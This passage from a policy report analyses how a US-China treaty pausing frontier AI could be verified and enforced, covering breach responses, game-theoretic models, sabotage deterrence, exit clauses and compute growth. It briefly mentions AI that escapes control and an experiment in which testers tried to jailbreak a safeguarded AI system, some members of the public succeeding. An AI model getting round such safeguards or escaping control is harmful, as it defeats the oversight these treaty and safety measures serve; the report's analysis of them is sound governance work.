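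Robichaud finds it encouraging that the nuclear system was weak at first and took about three decades to mature. India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme prompted the main improvements. An AI agreement could also start weak, but it could not wait thirty years for a series of shocks to strengthen it, because a rival might need only nine months to catch up. From the start, its inspectors would need the power to look for what a state has not declared, a power the IAEA's members approved only in 1997.

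## Preparing a response to a breach

When inspectors find a secret training run, the other government still has to act before the response window in Gan's model closes. If catching up takes nine months and inspectors need six to find the run, the government has three months to question the violator, consult its allies and restart its laboratories. It can save much of that time by deciding before it signs the treaty how it will respond to each kind of breach.

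### Six possible answers

| Response | Evidence it needs | Time it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An unexplained discrepancy | Days or weeks | A cheat can use the talks to gain time |
| Publicity | Proof that outsiders will believe | Weeks | It may reveal how the accuser found out |
| Suspending one's own duties | A serious breach, not a clerical one | Immediate, if the treaty allows it | The other side may do the same, which ends the limits |
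| Sanctions | Enough to persuade other governments to join | Months or years | They also hurt the states that impose them |
| Resumed development | Confidence that the rival is really advancing | Weeks or months to restart | It brings back the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce |
| Sabotage or force | The location and purpose of a particular site | Fast to carry out, slow to prepare | War, and an end to inspections |

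The response should match the evidence. The unexplained chip-hours in the earlier data-centre example would justify questions and another visit, whereas an undeclared site with thousands of running chips would justify a much stronger response. But inspectors will sometimes be wrong, and a government that restarts development because of a false alarm begins the race itself.

Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend the treaty. A government that suspends a limit does not have to exceed it right away. It could suspend its training cap at once, as a warning, and start a large training run only if the rival did not back down.

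The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions and visa bans, and would have its members disrupt work on superintelligence if necessary. Those measures might stop a small state but are much less likely to stop the United States or China, so those two would have to deter each other mainly by threatening to resume development.

### Do penalties make treaties work?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. The review found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security.

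Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body was the only design choice that seemed to help. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no link between better results and procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. That looks discouraging for a treaty built around inspections.

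The evidence is thin, however. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. The result for enforcement outside trade therefore rests on two environmental treaties and does not directly test penalties in arms control. "Oversight" also means different things in different treaties. In a human rights treaty it often means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from an inspector checking serial numbers.

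The review also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because the drafters weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This is a reason to settle the core of an AI agreement among a few states. The review is more useful as a warning against signing a treaty without penalties than as a guide to which penalties work.

### Six years over one missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how slowly a government can respond even when it is sure of a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and after that each side had only its own intelligence to check compliance.

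American officials raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department stated publicly, in its annual compliance report, that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. The report gave few details, and Washington did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied everything and demanded specifics.

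Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in November 2018. Russia had first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, then over a short distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from a fixed launcher for missiles not meant for use on land. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia had developed a mobile missile with the banned range.

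In the meantime, Washington tried most responses short of force. The treaty's commission for disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without result, and by early 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. That December the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies and began research on its own missile, which the treaty permitted as long as the United States did not test one. NATO endorsed the American finding a year later. Russia then displayed a launcher and a missile canister and claimed a range of 480 kilometres, just under the limit, but nobody can determine a missile's range from its canister. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

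On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

None of these responses persuaded Russia to give up the missile. The slow approach did win the support of NATO allies, and withdrawal freed the United States to build missiles to counter China, which the treaty had never bound. But withdrawal also removed the last legal limit on how many such missiles Russia could deploy.

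A government that took six years to respond to a breach of an AI treaty would be acting long after it had lost the race. Washington took that long partly because it had evidence it could not publish. Instruments that both sides own, such as the network recorders proposed for data centres, would help because an accuser could publish their readings without exposing a spy.

### Sanctions, strikes and lost inspectors in Iran

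The United States, one of the states that had promised Iran relief from sanctions, was the first to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal. In return for that relief, Iran had accepted strict limits on enrichment, as the Stimson Center's *The Wall of Mistrust Grows Thicker Between the US and Iran* recounts. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

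Iran complied for another year after the American withdrawal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran, European Countries Hold ‘Frank, Constructive’ Talks to Break Nuclear Stalemate* reports that it then rebuilt its stockpile, enriched to higher levels and installed faster centrifuges. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimates that this could supply up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The withdrawal had weakened the main deterrent against cheating, because a state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose.

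On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined the 12-day war, striking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes appear to have stopped work there. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

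But the strikes also ended inspections that The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes as near-daily. The IAEA no longer knows where the highly enriched uranium is. It has never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know its exact location, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Before the war, outsiders knew how much material Iran had declared and could monitor it, but now they can only view damaged buildings from above.

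Sanctions followed in September 2025. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure called snapback, under which a party to the deal could complain to the Security Council and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could normally have protected Iran with its veto, but not here, because the sanctions returned by default. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only four members voted to keep them lifted. The United States had tried the same procedure in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

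Snapback worked as designed but achieved little. Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions (Iran International, *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*). Iran suspended an arrangement it had made in Cairo that same month to let inspectors back in, then cancelled it when the IAEA's board passed a resolution in November urging Iran to cooperate (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

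A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but none of the bombed sites. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to those sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that an inspection was really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

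A government that expects to be bombed after an inspection has good reason to refuse one, whether or not it is hiding a weapon. Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason in the 1990s. The problem could be worse for AI, because a register of chips would also give a rival the address of every large data centre.

### When a threat to restart is believable

A threat to resume AI development deters a cheat only if the cheat expects the other government to carry it out. After finding a breach, that government can restart, which leads to a race, or wait while the rival advances. Gan shows that restarting is the better choice if

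(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

- p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe when one state advances and when both do.
- χ (chi) is the share of strategic control that the government expects from a race.
- Z is the value of full control, and Y the value of survival without it.
- c − d is how much more it costs to race than to pause.

The left side is the control the government can expect to recover, reduced by the chance that nobody survives. The right side is the extra cost of racing plus the extra danger to what the country would have kept anyway. In Gan's example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the threat is believable.

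Changing one belief at a time shows how easily it can stop being so:

| What the government believes | Value of restarting | Value of waiting | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example: 20% risk if one state advances, 40% if both do | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The risk is 60% if both advance, and still 20% if one does | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| The risk is 60% in either case | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
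| Survival is worth 4, as much as full control | 2.8 | 3.0 | No |
| It would win only 20% of control in a race | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |

How a government responds to a breach depends on how much danger its own restart would add. In the second row, each state wants to advance while the other waits, but neither wants to race. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The cheating state can expect the other to give way, because joining in would triple the danger. In the third row, the danger is just as great, but the cheating state has already created it by advancing alone, so the other government can restart without becoming less safe.

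The last row is a problem for the weaker state because, with Gan's other inputs, a government's threat is believable only if it expects more than a third of control from a race. The earlier estimates of what a follower needs under a limit assumed that it could make this threat. Better terms would therefore not be enough for followers that expect 30 per cent or less. They would need another way to punish the leader, possibly Beijing's control over rare earths.

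Gan's game normally assumes lower risks than his simulation of the race does. When he uses the simulation's figures in the game, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a completed three-year joint pause only 2.3 per cent. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat is believable from the first day, but both governments gain less from restraint and will pay for less monitoring.

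A treaty could be weakest in its first months, when the danger gives both sides the most reason to sign it. The two governments are less likely to cheat if they agree about the danger, because a state that expects its own secret programme to end in disaster has little reason to start one. The worst case is a state that thinks AI is fairly safe cheating on one that thinks it is deadly. During the first months, the parties would need other protection, such as sealed hardware or chip deliveries that stop after a breach.

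A threat to restart partially would also be more credible, because carrying it out would add less danger than an all-out race. Gan's game allows only a pause or a race, but in the earlier example with a 100-point lead, the leader could stay in front at about a fifth of full speed.

The response would also need to be ready. Gan's minimum response window of 6.9 months does not include the time it takes to restart. If the follower needs nine months to catch up, the laboratories must be running again within about two months of the finding. Snapback offers one model for dividing those two months. The accused state would have 30 days to explain itself and admit inspectors. If it had not satisfied them by then, the other side's limits would lapse without a vote. That side's laboratories would have kept the staff and plans needed to restart, and would have another 30 days to do so.

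### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project that seems close to superintelligence. It would have reason to fear such a project, since the rival might lose control of the system, or might keep control and dominate everyone else. If each state knows that its own attempt would provoke sabotage, none should try. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and believe it already exists between the great powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they see no way to verify or enforce it, and because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it.

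Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. To keep these from leading to war, governments would explain the steps to each other beforehand, build large data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. They would also let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

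The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the logic is different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of the race, sets out the nuclear case. Suppose that a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π (pi), and that failure brings retaliation costing D. If the strike itself costs I, it is worth launching only for a prize larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

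If D is 100 and we ignore I, a prize of about 11 justifies a strike that has a 90% chance of working. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to exceed 900. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore deter attack. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a state with controlled superintelligence would leave its rivals nothing to retaliate with, so the rivals would have to act before the system was finished.

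Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They use it to answer Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project in advance, so it can work even if nobody learns who was responsible.

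AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see the danger in time. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that any race to superintelligence would suffer from poor visibility. Both points are fair, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a strategy that depends on judging how close a rival is to superintelligence than for a cap that depends on counting chips.

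Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state at all, because the state would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. In a hypothetical case where a project costs 1 and success is worth 10, the state should go ahead unless sabotage works at least nine times in ten. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state goes ahead, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project and might choose less dangerous methods. Their reply is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it gives up much of the claim that no state would dare to try.

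*Against racing to AGI* questions how long such a standoff could last. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to disable, and each threatened strike could set off a wider war, even a nuclear one. The paper accepts that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last for ever either. They hope it holds for some years, until states have built the inspections that a verified agreement needs.

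The real disagreement is over whether threats of sabotage would help states reach that point. Hendrycks and Khoja liken their approach to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote this in September 2025, three months after the first strikes. Fourteen months later, the damaged plants were still idle, but a second war had broken out and inspectors were still locked out. The Iranian case suggests that attacks can delay a programme while destroying the openness that Hendrycks and Khoja want threats to produce.

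An AI treaty could reduce this conflict by protecting the sites that states declare. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The United States and China could promise not to attack or sabotage any registered data centre as long as inspectors had full access to it. Hidden sites would not be protected, so both governments would have a reason to declare what they have.

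## Setting the length, the reviews and the way out

Before signing, each government will ask how it could leave. It would be agreeing with a rival it does not trust to limit a technology whose dangers and benefits nobody can yet measure, and a lawful way out reduces that risk. But the rival would have the same right, and if either of the two leading powers left, the agreement would end for both.

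Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and warns that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules. A rival can also respond more easily to an open withdrawal than to secret cheating, which comes without notice. If a state gives four months' notice and keeps admitting inspectors, the other side has four months to prepare its laboratories.

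The right to leave can weaken an agreement even while everyone is in it, because a government can threaten to withdraw unless it gets better terms. If the limits have a known end date, companies can spend the last months preparing large training runs. Finke adds that opponents of renewal can organise around that date.

### Four endings

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of eight agreements on weapons and the environment. None says under what conditions the limits would end because they had done their job. The clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early:

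| Agreement | Length | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | Three months | North Korea, in dispute |
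| New START | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months | Nobody; it expired |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |

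Japan gave notice under the naval treaty in December 1934 because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American and British ones. One member's notice ended the limits for all five, so they lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000. Two years was a useful warning because the ship took four years to complete. Governments would have much less time to respond to a new AI programme.

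The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and left that judgement to the departing party alone. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June, although Russia was complying. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, explains that American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from states such as Iran and North Korea. He links this decision and the later American withdrawal from the Iran deal to a wider doubt among many countries about whether the United States is a reliable negotiating partner. Chinese negotiators could raise the same doubt about an AI treaty with a similar clause.

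North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that the withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many governments have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and the United States regards North Korea as still in breach of the treaty. The legal dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty that supplies chips to its members should require any state that leaves to return them or keep them under inspection.

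New START expired in February 2026 without either party having withdrawn. The United States and Russia had extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, alleging American violations. Since the expiry, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Perkovich argues that when the balance of military capabilities shifts against one party after signature, that party becomes interested in cheating or leaving unless the others agree to adjust the terms. This explanation fits Japan well. The balance in AI can shift within months, so the parties to an AI treaty need to be able to change the limits at each review as well as renew them.

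### Deciding later what would lift the limits

Finke sets four tests for a condition that would relax a cap on training compute. The most important is accuracy, which means that the condition should hold only when the danger really has fallen. After that comes sovereignty, or how far a government stays free to leave if its assessment changes. The remaining tests are verifiability, meaning that all parties can tell whether the condition holds, and precedent in earlier treaties. None of Finke's candidates does well on all four:

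| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
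| A new body sets the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Progress in safety is also hard to measure. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

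Finke therefore recommends leaving the decision until later. In 1985 the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. Finke would apply the limits on AI from the first day and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

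This lets any party end the limits by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension. It would be safer for the limits to continue until the parties agree on conditions. A dissatisfied government could still leave, but it would have to give notice and answer for the decision.

Finke would let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period based on how long data centres take to build. Suppose a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four. Four months is shorter notice than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements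 in an earlier study.

The reasoning holds only if the cap is high, at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower cap, which an outsider might already have enough chips to exceed. No practical notice period would protect members against that.

Notice has a different purpose between the two leading powers, where it gives the state that stays in the treaty time to restart. Four months' notice would cover the two months that the snapback plan allows for a restart. But this works only if the departing state keeps to the limits and admits inspectors until the notice period ends, so the treaty should require both.

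### Why an agreement has a clock

A pause can become harder to maintain over time even if neither side wants to leave. In Gan's model, a pause stops research on more capable AI but not the installation of chips, and compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme could work twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two.

In the earlier example of the simple catch-up formula, the follower added 3.4 points a month through its own research and needed 12 months to close a 100-point gap. If it starts after a year of faithful compliance, the gap is still 100 points, but its own research adds 6.8 points a month and it needs only 8.2 months. After two years, its own research adds 13.6 points a month and it needs 5.1 months, though inspectors would see no change in either side's AI systems.

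Gan's full model gives similar figures, and the game between the two governments shows what they mean for an agreement:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
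| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each side, so by month 24 both would rather race than accept enough inspection. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the shortest that monitoring can cover at a level both sides would accept.

The same rule can therefore work at first and fail later. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to expose any cheating within a year, and the follower breaks out at month 12 of the pause. If inspectors discover this ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader 8.6 months after breaking out. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens as the pause goes on, or an earlier restart.

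The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
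| The follower relies less on copying and needs nine months to catch up | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of control from a race | 2.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never holds |

The 31.8-month figure is a minimum. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months, and the leader is due to restart before a cheat could overtake it.

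Matched safety research makes compliance more valuable. If both governments promise to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check it, Gan estimates that the danger remaining after a 36-month joint pause falls by about a third. In the game, this raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves the value of an unanswered breakout unchanged. Each side then gains less by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement can survive with a window of only 5.4 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety programme raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

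With the more prudent catch-up time of nine months, an agreement between the United States and China holds for only eight months. If restarting also takes two months, it holds for less than one month. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 14 months. Cheap inspection and laboratories that are ready to restart therefore matter more than the exact length written into the treaty.

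All these dates depend on inputs Gan assumed, including the cost of monitoring and what each government thinks control is worth. With the much higher risks from Gan's simulation of the race, the agreement holds only from month 6.1, when the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement lapses almost at once. The model gives good reason to expect the response window to shrink while compute grows, but we cannot use it to predict when a real agreement would fail.

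### Plan A's five years

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of Plan A on 9 July 2026. The plan has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two powers reach a deal in 2029 and begin a five-year pause in 2035. The pause is more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's main example.

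However, Plan A also slows the growth of compute. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, takes the planned growth rates from one of the plan's supplements in its critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by between 26 and 100 per cent a year until 2040. In Gan's example, it grows fourfold a year.

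By 2035 the two countries would be much closer than they are today, because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms and lets China build up its compute. Gan's formula for equal rivals is therefore the better test. The agreement holds until month

d* = ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1) / (e^(γw) − 1)] / γ

- γ (gamma) is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute.
- Δ (delta) is the lead, in months, that would make a breakout decisive.
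- w is the shortest response window that affordable monitoring can cover, which is 6.9 months in the example.

If a 12-month lead would be decisive, the formula gives these results:

| Growth of compute in a year | Months the agreement holds | The same with monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as in Gan's example | 12 | 26 |
| 100 per cent, Plan A's highest rate | 22 | 48 |
| 58 per cent, in the middle of its range | 32 | More than 60 |
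| 26 per cent, its lowest rate | 60 | More than 60 |

A five-year pause therefore passes the test only if compute grows at the lowest rate in Plan A's range or monitoring is much cheaper than Gan assumes. Monitoring could be cheaper, since Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new centre.

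The assumption of a 12-month lead is probably too generous. Plan A pauses when AI is already as good as top human experts, and such AI could speed up its own development, causing a takeoff. Forethought estimates that compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Gan's gentler assumption about compute, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Inspectors could not expose a breakout and governments could not restart their laboratories that quickly, however much they spent.

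Plan A accounts for this by relying on a different threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. If either country broke the deal, both would lose the new data centres and fall back on smaller reserves that reflect the balance of power before the deal.

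Forethought mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. After an American breach, China would have to choose between racing and destroying both countries' data centres, probably along with chip factories and much of the wider economy. Destroying the data centres would also harm China's own position, because under Plan A it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves. A government that cared enough about control would at least want to carry out a threat to restart. China would carry out the threat of destruction only if it still believed, years after signing, that a race would be disastrous for everyone.

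### Freezing the chips as well

If the parties also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay at 12 months. Forethought leans towards starting this way, by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software.

Freezing chips does not help much if research on algorithms continues in public. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and a secret programme can use every improvement, its research would speed up as much as if its chips tripled every year. By Gan's formula, an agreement between equal rivals would then hold for about 15 months. The freeze therefore needs the restrictions on research that inspectors find hardest to check.

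*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's designers, defends letting compute grow. It argues that adding chips is a safer way to improve AI than refining algorithms, because algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas inspectors can count and guard chips. Developers with plenty of compute can also use safer but less efficient methods, such as a large model that reasons in readable text in place of a smaller one whose reasoning nobody can follow. A freeze would mean losing these advantages, as well as computing power for hospitals and businesses.

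The essay puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50 per cent with a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the first two assume the slowdown lasts ten years. The essay also cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within that time. If a freeze on chips made the deal more likely to survive, or a breakdown less dangerous, the gap between the first two figures would narrow.

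A freeze would also preserve the American advantage in chips, which China is unlikely to accept. Raising China's permitted stock each year, as suggested earlier, would help persuade it but would also shorten the response window. Gan finds that if the follower learns nothing from the leader, an agreement can start only when the follower is at least 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months with half, and 11.6 months with the same amount. China is six to seven months behind with about a sixteenth of American compute. On these figures, China's compute could rise to a quarter of America's, but not to half unless monitoring became cheaper.

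Forethought's best argument for starting with a freeze is that governments can reverse it. They can allow more chips later if they learn to verify compliance quickly. But if they let compute grow first and verification proves too slow, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories, which few would agree to do. A treaty should start by freezing total compute, except for any agreed increase for China, and allow more only as inspection improves.

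### Reviews that keep pace

Frequent reviews can also protect a leader by keeping each pause short. After a secret breakout, the leader is exposed only until it responds or the agreed pause ends, whichever comes first. If the pause ends before the follower could catch up, the follower cannot get ahead during it by cheating. A six-month term would be short enough at first against a follower that needs nine months to catch up. If compute kept growing at Gan's rate, the catch-up time would fall to 5.9 months after a year, so the terms would have to get shorter.

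The protection disappears if governments renew as a formality, because a government that is cheating can continue from one term to the next. Each renewal should therefore depend on a completed inspection of both sides. If the inspectors had finished their work, the limits would continue without a vote. If one government had kept them out, the other's limits would lapse. New START had no such rule, and its limits stayed in force for almost six years after inspections stopped.

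## Taking the first steps between the United States and China

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents. Neither had accepted any limit on how fast it develops AI or how capable its systems may become.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

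Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, hoped to use them to keep powerful models from non-state actors, while China wanted technical exchanges rather than political ones.

The written commitments date from Xi's state visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's list of the outcomes. The seventh item sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that lists the same two steps but calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China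 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would then tell the other.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This was what the American side hoped for, and it did not bind either government.

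Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. On the day they met, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin did put an older principle in writing, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the nearest Chinese wording on AI, from a Xinhua report in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, without mentioning armed forces.

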